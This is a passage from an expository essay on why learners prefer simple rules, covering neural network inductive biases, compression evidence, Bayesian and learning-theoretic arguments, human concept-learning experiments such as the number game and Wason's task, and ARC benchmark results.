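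Every training string obeys both rules, so the training data don't determine what a model should do here. The table gives the percentage of such prompts that each type of network completed according to the unbroken rule, averaged over five training runs. Mamba is a newer design that, like the LSTM, reads a text in order while updating an internal memory. "Chance" is the score for picking every symbol at random.

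| Rule still possible to follow | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0 | 86.2 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15.4 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 12.7 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
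| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | Alphabetical order | 0.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 12.7 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The third row shows underdetermination most clearly. On ordinary prompts, all three networks followed both rules every time, and their test losses were nearly equal. But on the broken prompts, the transformer kept the numbers equal about twice as often as the other two. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the networks' inductive biases.

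No architecture did best on every task. Transformers did well with brackets and matching numbers but badly with odd and even. They also failed to learn odd and even reliably for ordinary prompts. In the first row, the transformer's score had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the five runs, so the random starting weights made a large difference.

Mészáros and colleagues connect these results to simplicity by watching a transformer learn the language in the third row. It first favoured strings with all the a's before the b's, and only later those that also had equal numbers of each. They argue that the ordering rule is simpler, so a learner that tries simple rules first would learn in this order. They also define an ideal predictor, based on Solomonoff's, that would complete broken prompts according to the simplest explanations of the training data. But nobody has shown that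 following the unbroken rule is always the simplest continuation. A program that checks the order first and stops at the first mistake might be just as short. The scores therefore measure whether a model keeps following one rule after another is broken, which is not quite the same as a preference for simplicity.

During *in-context learning*, a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A preference for simple rules can come from the training data, as with the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the output of random programs. If long programs had been more common in that data, the same training objective would have rewarded a preference for complex rules. We can't work out the preferences of a model trained on ordinary text this way, because nobody knows how often each kind of rule occurs in that text. Training data are probably not the only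 source, since even untrained language models favoured low-complexity sequences in work by Goldblum and colleagues, cited by Mészáros and colleagues.

An experiment also suggests that networks' preference for simplicity is easier to change than people's. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between a simpler and a more complex explanation of uncertain data, and people tended to choose the simpler one. They kept this preference even when it worked against them, while certain artificial networks did not.

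## Why expect the simpler rule to be the right one?

A common explanation of why neural networks predict well is that training picks a simple rule from the many that fit the data. This explains their success only if simple rules tend to be right, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has shown this. The explanation sounds like Occam's razor, but the razor's older use in learning theory did not have this gap.

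The older theory is about classes of rules. If a class has low capacity and the sample is large enough, a theorem guarantees that training error will probably be close to true error, whatever the subject. Calling such a class "simple" just names a property that the theorem already connects to good prediction. With networks, researchers start from a property of a single rule, such as small weights, smoothness or a short program, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for any of these properties. If someone said that a network predicts well because its weights are small, we would ask why small weights should help, but we could easily miss that question if they said the network was "simple".

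The older guarantee can't be extended to a network that fits noisy data perfectly. Suppose 10 per cent of all labels are random mistakes. Even the best possible rule then gets 10 per cent of new cases wrong. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, so its generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it was trained on.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, had already pointed to a theorem about single rules that generalises the Occam bound by allowing any prior in place of description lengths. A rule with more prior weight gets a tighter guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, but it is loose if the prior suits the problem badly. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability.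 Unlike capacity, the bound also depends on whether the labels are true or random, because a network that has memorised random labels doesn't compress well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the rules that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. This seems right as a point about explanation. Once training has produced a network that fits and compresses, Wilson's guarantee holds for that network. But a long rule with the same prior weight would have the same guarantee, and the bound doesn't explain why a short rule fitted in the first place. Explaining that requires a reason to expect real problems to have rules that are short in the languages people use.

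### Is the world simple?

One possible reason is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we have to start from some such principle. Goldblum and colleagues instead offer evidence by measuring how far real datasets compress.

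Fewer than one file in 2^99 can be shortened by 100 bits, because there are so few short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. If every possible dataset of the original size were equally likely, the chance of getting one this compressible would be less than one in 10^1,292,913,987.

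Some of that saving comes from the wasteful way computers store text. To separate this from real structure, the researchers shuffled the data and compressed them again. The shuffled reviews took 836.7 megabytes, more than twice as much. The difference was smaller for LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, which took 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 after shuffling. These figures are upper limits, and a better compressor would probably find more structure.

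Labels can be compressed too. Recording random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, or 3.32 bits per label. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent, a suitable code needs only 0.15 bits for that label, although the total must also include a description of the network. Goldblum and colleagues used this method to greatly compress the labels in CIFAR-10 and in most of the tabular datasets they tried. They also gave tabular data, such as records of airline delays, to a network designed for pictures, treating each column as a pixel. The network still predicted well, and a compression bound accounted for most of its accuracy.

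This is overwhelming evidence that datasets are not all equally likely, but much weaker evidence that the simplest rule that fits is the right one. A full dataset can follow a short rule that is not the shortest one fitting the part we have seen. Records of green emeralds also compress equally well whether people describe them using "green" or "grue".

The past success of simple rules can't justify preferring them, because the argument would be circular in the way Hume described. "Simple rules always work" and "simple rules work until today" both fit the record, and the only reason to prefer the first is that it is simpler, so we would be relying on the preference we were trying to justify. Someone who already trusts induction can still learn from the record which kinds of simplicity have worked in which subjects.

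The simplest rule that fits the data can be wrong even in a world that favours short programs. In *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021) assume that data come from such a world. They prove that every learning algorithm will, on some large datasets, settle on a rule that passes all the algorithm's checks but is too simple. Up to a constant factor that depends on the algorithm, each of these misleading datasets is at least as probable as any other particular dataset of its size or larger. This doesn't show that misleading datasets are common, because the theorem compares each one with other individual datasets, not with all of them together. The theorem also applies only above a size given by the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so that size may be far larger than any real dataset.

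### Data that people have selected

Perhaps the data are simple because of how people produce them. For CIFAR-10, people chose categories they could recognise and name, such as frogs and ships, rather than arbitrary ones, such as photographs taken on an odd-numbered day. They then collected pictures to match. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that this kind of work may leave simple patterns in a dataset even though nobody puts a particular pattern there by hand. The network has to learn the pattern from the pixels' colour values alone.

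This is plausible for labelled photographs, and it is a weaker claim than saying that everything is simple. It fits less well with other data, such as the text that language models learn from. That text comes largely from the internet, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the people who build a dataset from it do little more than mark something as language.

We can't tell from the compression results whether the simplicity comes from the world or from how the data were selected. People produced the Amazon reviews and recorded speech, and other people gathered them into datasets for machine learning. A better test would compare curated data with raw measurements of the same subject. If selection explains why simple rules succeed, they should also do worse outside the curated data, as when a network trained on chosen pictures has to label whatever a camera records.

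### Assumptions about one domain

A more modest justification is only that certain simple rules work in certain subjects. Batterman and Woodward make this case for photographs in work from 2025 that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss. Real images are a very special subset of all possible grids of pixels, with characteristic correlations among many pixels at once and statistics that change with scale according to a power law. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks succeed on images because they are good at finding and using this structure.

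A claim like this is easier to defend than one about the whole world because researchers can check it by measuring photographs. It also fits the finding by Teney and colleagues that the usual preference for simple functions suits image classification better than it suits many tables of data. But if the statistics of photographs explain the success, simplicity explains less of it. "Simple" may then be just a convenient label for rules that suit photographs, and it gives little guidance in a subject that nobody has measured.

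A mild preference for simplicity may do little harm even when it is wrong. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 on three problems of varying complexity. A third model also had degree 15, but with a penalty on each coefficient that grew with the power of x. It did at least as well as the other two for every amount of data, because it used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. This is a good argument for a preference weak enough for data to override. But Wilson still had to choose to favor low powers, and the model would need more data to learn a curve dominated by its fifteenth power.

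### The Bayesian Occam factor

Bayesian statistics seems to favour simple rules even without assuming that the world is simple. Suppose we are about to make ten yes-or-no observations. One rule predicts ten yeses. A more flexible rule gives the same probability to each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. We consider the two rules equally likely, and then see ten yeses. The first rule gave this outcome a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 1/1,024, so the odds are now 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first. Any other sequence would have refuted the first rule. The flexible rule ends up less probable because it spread its probability over outcomes that did not happen. Statisticians call this penalty the *Occam factor*.

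The size of the penalty depends on how the flexible rule spreads its probability. "A coin of unknown bias", with every bias equally likely, gives ten yeses a probability of 1/11, so it loses by only 11 to 1. Wilson similarly argues that a comparison of this kind in Christopher Bishop's textbook favours polynomials of intermediate degree because the prior treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that expects smaller coefficients on higher powers, the comparison could favour a polynomial of any degree, so the Occam factor isn't a count of parameters.

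It also doesn't help us choose between doubling and the circle rule. Both give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 a probability of 1, so the prior odds between them don't change. The same is true of "green" and "grue".

The factor also doesn't favour short descriptions. A table of ten patternless answers predicts a single outcome too, so if those answers come up, it beats the flexible rule by the same 1,024 to 1. This seems absurd because nobody would have given that table as much prior weight as the whole flexible rule. The flexible rule amounts to picking one of 1,024 tables at random, so if we have no reason to single out a table, we should give it 1/1,024 of the flexible rule's weight, which cancels the factor exactly. "Ten yeses" keeps its advantage only if we give it more prior weight than an arbitrary table, and that is the preference for simple rules we wanted to justify.

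### When a taste for simplicity pays

Gilboa and Samuelson compare agents by their long-run success. In each period an agent predicts 0 or 1 and scores a point if the prediction is right. The true rule comes from a countable list, such as all computable rules, and the data contain no noise. An agent that always uses the simplest rule that fits the data so far averages 1 point per period in the long run. An agent that considers only fit averages 0.5, because in every period some of the rules that fit predict 0 and others predict 1, and it has no reason to favour either group.

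The proof resembles Gold's argument about learners that go down a list, and in both the order need not run from simple to complex. The result shows that a fixed order helps, but it doesn't show that short rules should come first.

An agent can do without a ranking. Gilboa and Samuelson consider one that picks at random from the rules that fit the data and keeps its choice until it fails. If each random choice has at least some fixed positive chance of picking the true rule, the agent will eventually pick it and keep it, so it also scores 1. It succeeds by keeping a rule that works and not ignoring any candidate forever.

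Any finite number of mistakes also leaves a long-run average unchanged, so the agent may make many before it reaches the true rule. Gilboa and Samuelson show that when earlier points count for more than later ones, a preference for simplicity still helps if the agent is patient enough. How patient it must be depends on the true rule, which the agent doesn't know.

Noise makes simplicity more important. Suppose each observation has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The true rule will then fit about 90 per cent of the data, while some more complex rule will always fit all of it. An agent that insists on the best fit will discard the true rule and keep switching between rules that happen to fit the errors. It does better to set a threshold slightly below 90 per cent and use the simplest rule that fits at least that share of the data.

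Even this can fail, as Gilboa and Samuelson show by constructing a group of simple rules. Each rule predicts well while the agent is using another, and badly as soon as the agent adopts it. If the agent accepts rules that fit at least 80 per cent of the data, 18 such rules are enough to reduce its long-run score to 0.1. The agent can avoid this by preferring rules that have fitted well consistently, not just at the moment of choice. Its score can then come as close as we like to 0.9, the best possible.

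### Fewest changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly looked for an advantage that does depend on which rules come first. In one example, a machine releases marbles at unpredictable times and eventually stops for good, and we want to know how many it will release in total. The simplest answer at any time is the number we have seen so far. If we always give that answer and the total is n, we start at zero and change our minds n times.

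Suppose we instead guess one before any marble has appeared. If none comes for long enough, we must change to zero, since otherwise we would stay wrong forever if the machine is empty. A marble may then appear and force us back to one, and each further marble forces another change, so a total of n can require n + 1 changes instead of n. Guessing ahead of the evidence therefore makes the worst case worse, and Kelly proved results of this kind for more general problems.

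This is an advantage for anyone who has to revise a theory, and the argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But it doesn't show that our current guess is right, or how likely it is to be right. After three marbles, the most efficient method is to answer three. If the machine holds 300, that answer is wrong and we will have to change it 297 more times, even though we followed the method correctly. Kelly compares the argument to directing a lost driver to the motorway, which is good advice even from someone who doesn't know where the driver is going.

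### The least restrictive rule

Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that learners should prefer weak hypotheses to short ones. In Bennett's framework, a hypothesis is a statement that permits some possibilities and excludes others, and its *weakness* is the number of possibilities it permits. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, because it excludes almost everything. Bennett recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that still gives exactly the right answers on the training cases, so that explanations are "no more specific than necessary."

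The weakest hypothesis is not always the shortest. For example, of six possible situations, the condition "z" holds in two and "j and k" holds in four. Both pick out the right answers in training, but "z" is shorter, while "j and k" is weaker because it holds in more situations. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to be right beyond the training cases, because each extra possibility a hypothesis permits there doubles the number of tasks it covers.

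Bennett also tested the idea on binary arithmetic with four bits of input, which gives 16 cases for each operation. A program saw some of the cases and then had to reproduce all 16. The table shows how often it got all 16 right.

| Operation | Cases seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
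| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did clearly better than the shortest, except on addition with six cases, where the difference is well within the margin of error. But these are tiny problems, and "shortest" means the fewest parts in a logical statement, not the shortest program. The experiment therefore counts against one measure of simplicity, and a different measure might have done better.

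The theorem also depends on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Wolpert gives equal weight to every rule, and under that weighting no learner has an advantage on unseen cases. Bennett gets a different result by giving equal weight to every task, as the framework defines tasks, because a weaker hypothesis covers more of them. Bennett acknowledges that another preference may work better for someone who expects certain tasks more than others. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because it counts only possibilities that the vocabulary can express.

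A learner could follow both Bennett's advice and the Occam factor, even though the Occam factor favours specific rules. It favours them for excluding outcomes that did not occur, whereas weakness favours a rule that excludes little about cases nobody has seen. Following both would not help with emeralds, because "green" and "grue" fit the past equally well and each permits exactly one colour for every emerald that people find after 2100.

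## What does it add to know that a person chose the rule?

A person chose the rule behind almost every sequence puzzle, whereas nobody chose the colour of emeralds. A puzzle solver can therefore draw on plenty of evidence about which rules people tend to choose. A *human-designable prior* weights each rule by how likely a person would be to choose it. The *intended rule* is the one that whoever built the task or chose the examples had in mind.

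After seeing some examples, the solver multiplies two probabilities for each rule:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(a person chooses the rule) × P(that person then gives these examples).

Doubling and the circle rule both produce 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so the numbers alone cannot separate them, but a person's decision about where to stop can. In a school quiz, doubling might be 50 times as common as the circle rule (the figures here are invented). A teacher with doubling in mind might stop at 16 half the time. A teacher with the circle rule in mind would usually go on to 31, because stopping at 16 would suggest doubling, and might stop at 16 only one time in 20. Stopping at 16 therefore favours doubling by another 10 to 1, which brings the odds to 500 to 1. In a lecture on misleading patterns, the speaker is quite likely to choose the circle rule and sure to stop at 16, so 31 may be the better answer.

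This prior differs from one based on program length. A *pseudorandom generator* is a short program whose output looks like coin tosses. One common kind multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after a division. Such a program might take 200 bits to write down, but hardly anyone would set its output as a puzzle, because nobody could solve it. Any child could choose the rule "pictures of cats", but a program that recognises cats from pixel colours might take a million bits. The universal prior would then give the generator 2^999,800 times the weight of the cat rule.

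Background information closes part of this gap. If a learner can consult a large collection of captioned photographs, a short program can point to the cat rule instead of spelling it out. Ebtekar and colleagues handle long but familiar information this way. But the generator's program is still short too, so a prior over what people choose must assign the generator a lower probability for some reason other than length. That reason depends on the person's purpose, since someone writing software to deal cards would choose the generator.

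### The number game

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference with a game about sets of numbers. In Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. A player sees a few of the accepted numbers, then rates how likely the program is to accept others.

Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64, which fit both "powers of two" and "even numbers". The range contains six powers of two, from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers. If the examples are independent random draws from the numbers the rule accepts, their probability is (1/6)^4 under "powers of two" and (1/50)^4 under "even numbers". The ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1 in favour of "powers of two". After a single example it would be only about 8 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller sets the *size principle*.

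The ratio depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone draws four numbers from the whole range, regardless of the rule, and then reports that the program accepts them, the draw is equally probable under both rules. The ratio is then 1, and the player learns nothing about which rule is right. With this method, a rejected even number, such as 6, would be the useful evidence.

Size alone is not enough either, because the size principle always favours a rule that accepts only the examples shown. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts exactly the four numbers shown, so the principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)^4, or about 5 to 1. The player still rejects it because people choose it far less than a fifth as often as they choose "powers of two".

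Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 candidate rules. They are all 5,050 runs of consecutive numbers, such as "16 to 23", and 33 mathematical rules, such as "squares", "multiples of seven" and "ends in 6". Tenenbaum chose these two types based on earlier analyses of which digits people judge similar. The mathematical rules share half the prior weight equally, so each gets 1/66, whereas a run gets about 1/10,100 on average. The model predicts by a weighted vote among all rules that fit.

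After seeing only 16, the eight players gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 rated a little above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no familiar mathematical rule, they accepted numbers up to two or three beyond the examples and grew more doubtful of numbers farther away. The decline is gradual because the vote favors "16 to 23" over "15 to 24" by only about 2.4 to 1, so many overlapping runs still have some weight.

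The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. This fell to 74 per cent without the size principle, and to 47 per cent when a single best rule replaced the vote. The same approach worked for words. When people saw three toy or photographed dalmatians, each called a "blicket", they took the word to mean dalmatians and not dogs in general, though they were less sure when they saw only one.

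Eight players are very few, but a later dataset by Bigelow and Piantadosi has 272,700 responses. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes how AI agents searched that dataset and found a model in which people treat each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian would. If each example counted for half as much, the odds for "powers of two" would be about 70 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that the best predictions of people's answers came from a neural network trained first to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then on human responses. Tenenbaum's original model came second, so it captures much of what people do, though its 33 mathematical rules are surely not anyone's whole prior.

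*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) replaces the fixed list with rules written in English, which allows odd candidates such as "odds but also 16". There are then far too many possible rules to find the right one by chance, so drawing rules from the prior without looking at the examples fitted people's judgements poorly.

All of this concerns sets, whose members have no order. We can't tell from it how often people would choose doubling over the circle rule for a sequence, so the figure of 50 to 1 above remains a guess.

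### Examples from a teacher

A random draw is a poor model of a teacher, who picks examples to help. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two linked formulas:

P_teacher(examples | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | examples)^α

P_learner(rule | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | rule) × P(rule).

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner interprets the examples knowing this. The parameter α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the rule. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

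Each formula depends on the result of the other, so we start with a guess and apply them in turn, repeatedly. For example, suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10 and two rules are equally likely, "even numbers" (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) and "powers of two" (2, 4, 8). The learner sees one example, the number 8.

1. If the learner treats the 8 as a random draw, "powers of two" has a probability of 5/8.
2. A teacher of even numbers can see that 8 would mislead, while 6 or 10 would settle the matter. With α = 1, this teacher shows 8 with probability 3/25 instead of 1/5.
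3. A learner who knows this raises "powers of two" to about 74 per cent.
4. The teacher of even numbers then has even more reason to avoid 8, and so on. The learner's probability settles at 5/6.

The same 8 therefore gives "powers of two" a probability of 1/2 if someone drew it from all ten numbers, 5/8 if someone drew it at random from the numbers that fit the rule, and 5/6 if a helpful teacher picked it. The probability is highest with the teacher because the learner can also consider which examples the teacher left out.

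To test the theory, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about hidden rectangles. Students acting as teachers marked points inside or outside a rectangle to help someone else work out where it was. They put most of their inside points in the corners (87 per cent, after adjusting for area) and nearly all their outside points close to the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while students who picked the points themselves did not. The theory predicts this pattern, but the students who picked their own points also saw different points, so the two groups differed in more than their beliefs about a teacher.

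Even babies seem to treat some events as lessons. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and colleagues in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under container A, then hid it under container B while a ten-month-old watched. Babies often keep searching under A, and they did so much more when the adult had called their name and looked back and forth between them and the container. One reading is that the babies had learned "toys go under A" as a general rule and trusted it even though they had just seen the toy hidden under B.

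Helpful examples also break the assumptions behind the usual error bounds. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching text patterns by giving strings that do or do not match. Their examples came in clusters, such as a matching string followed by a near-copy that does not match. These are not independent draws from any distribution, so the PAC theorems, which assume i.i.d. examples, do not apply. A learner that expects the clusters can still learn much faster from them than from random strings.

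### When the examples mislead

A learner who wrongly assumes that a helpful teacher chose the examples will draw conclusions that are too narrow. The psychologist Peter Wason built a task in which almost everyone does this. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to "a simple rule that I have in mind". They could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

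The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was "numbers that go up in twos".

The size principle shows how reasonable that guess was. The numbers from 1 to 100 contain 161,700 increasing triples, of which only 96 go up in twos. If 2, 4, 6 were a random draw from the rule, this one example would favour "up in twos" by nearly 1,700 to 1. A teacher trying to convey "any increasing numbers" would be even less likely to choose it, and would do better with something like 3, 11, 58. Wason picked a triple that fits many rules more obvious than his own because he wanted to see whether people would test their guesses. In *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*, Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens similarly analyse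 the task as a piece of communication in which the opening example misleads.

That explains the wrong first guess better than it explains what the students did next. Students whose first guess was wrong had tried fewer than four triples on average before announcing it, compared with eight for those who were right. They also mostly proposed triples that fitted their own idea. A student who thinks the rule is "up in twos" and tries 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" under either that rule or the true one. Only a triple outside the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow. The size principle also no longer applies, because the student, not Wason, chose the triple, so each "yes" is no evidence for the smaller rule over the larger one.

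Trying triples that fit one's guess isn't always a mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes a later argument that such a test can refute the guess when the true rule is narrower. If the rule were "consecutive even numbers", then 3, 5, 7 would fit the guess "up in twos" but get a "no". So whether such tests are sensible depends on what kinds of rule the experimenter is likely to pick, and Wason's students had good reason to expect a narrow one.

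Language models have some of the same trouble. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on rule-discovery games based on Wason's task. Models trained to reason at length generally did better than the others, but none came close to the best possible play.

### A video game without familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines how much people's assumptions help them in practice. The researchers built a simple game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Players received no instructions about the goal. The researchers then changed how things looked but kept the layout, rewards and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

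| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures suggest the wrong meaning | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
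| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed together | 20 | 40 |

People playing the original game seem to have guessed the designer's plan, since nearly all of them went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 reached the key first. Misleading pictures, with coins and ice cream in place of the monster and spikes, slowed players more than plain blocks did, so a wrong belief about the designer was worse than none. Hiding more general cues hurt performance most, such as those suggesting that distinct objects are worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike.

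The 20-minute figure may be too low, because many people quit that version before finishing, and the researchers had to raise the pay to discourage this. A harder-to-read screen might also slow anyone down, whatever they assume. To check this, the researchers trained an AI agent by trial and error on a smaller game with similar changes. Its performance hardly changed, except that it needed almost twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this exception to the agent's network, which by design treats similar-looking patches of an image alike.

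Some of these assumptions are about the physical world rather than designers. People expect things to fall because things do fall, and turning the game on its side raised the time to about three minutes. But nobody learns from nature that a key on one platform opens a door on another.

In another game, with a robot and a princess, 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. The designers had hidden rewards in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

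### Puzzles built on shared assumptions

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, based a test on shared assumptions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the input into the output. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must then produce the output for a new input. The current format allows two attempts, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

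Three pairs, like any finite sample, do not determine the rule. If the output has nine cells and ten possible colours, a billion outputs are possible, and for each one some computable rule fits all three pairs and produces it. The marked answer is right only because the puzzle's author intended it and other people see the same pattern. Chollet therefore listed the assumptions a solver may rely on, drawing on research into *core knowledge*, the basic concepts that children acquire very early. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) summarises these assumptions as objects, goals, numbers and counting, and elementary geometry and topology. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, so that a machine and a person can start with roughly the same knowledge.

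A high score thus requires skill at reasoning and also a prior close enough to people's to prefer the rules that they prefer. For a long time machines lacked at least one of these. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder edition of the puzzles, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. By late 2026 several models scored above 90 per cent, as ARC Prize's *Results* show. (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs the tests.)

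The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must also work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features from the model's developer. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. The table shows the single ARC-AGI-3 score that ARC Prize lists for each model, without naming the setup.

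| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's listed score matches its result in the adapted setup. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes on each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

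ARC-AGI-2 is the more direct test of whether a model shares people's assumptions, since the solver sees only the example pairs. In a game, a player with the wrong idea can act on it, see it fail and try another, so good exploration can make up for a poor prior. But a player that uses fewer actions than people has little room for blind trial and error. ARC Prize doesn't take the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A solver can also get the right answer without using the intended rule, even on ARC.

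### Does human text supply the prior?

Language models should pick up something like a human-designable prior, because people wrote most of their training text, including quizzes, textbooks, computer programs and explanations of rules. A model that predicts this text well must give 32 a high probability after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and a lower but non-negligible one to 31, which mostly appears in discussions of the circle puzzle. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate a vote weighted by program length, and by the same reasoning, training on human text should approximate a vote weighted by what people write.

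However, how often people write about a rule doesn't quite match how often they would choose it. Writers dwell on surprising cases and leave out what everyone takes for granted, so the circle rule may be more common in articles about sequences than in actual quizzes. The right weights also differ between a school quiz and a lecture on misleading patterns, and a model has to infer the setting from the prompt.

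Early evidence from the number game was mixed. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples and compared its answers with people's. When people saw only the number 10, they accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted little besides 10. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched Tenenbaum's model about as closely as people's did. Bazigaran and Sohn also estimated that mathematical rules, as opposed to runs of neighbouring numbers, received 90 per cent of the prior weight for people and 100 per cent for o1-mini. Unlike people, o1-mini therefore seems not to have taken into account that 17 is close to 16. The answers of three other models, including GPT-4o, showed even less structure.

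Those models date from 2024, and the ARC scores suggest that current ones share far more of people's assumptions, at least about grids and small games. But the scores don't show whether those assumptions came from ordinary text. Developers also train models on large numbers of problems with known answers, and ARC's public puzzles are meant to expose solvers to the concepts they need. To separate these sources, someone would have to train similar models with and without such problems and compare which rules they prefer when several fit.

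### Beliefs about designers are also learned

A solver learns what examiners like from a finite number of past puzzles, so Lloyd's objection applies to the solver's beliefs about the next examiner. Like anyone trying to learn a bias from past problems, the solver needs a bias to begin with.

The new prior can give a much tighter error bound for rules that are natural to people but long to program, though it doesn't give a stronger kind of guarantee. The Occam bound accepts any weights fixed before seeing the data, so we can replace 2^(−L) with the chance that a person would choose each rule. Suppose one person in a million would choose the cat rule for a sorting task, and the rule then fits 10,000 random examples. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is (13.8 + 3.0) / 10,000, or about 0.17 per cent. With a weight based on a million-bit program, the same formula gave a useless bound of 6,900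 per cent. But the formula gives 0.17 per cent for *any* rule with the same weight and fit, including one that no person would pick, and it still requires random examples. It also doesn't guarantee that the designer's rule has a high weight.

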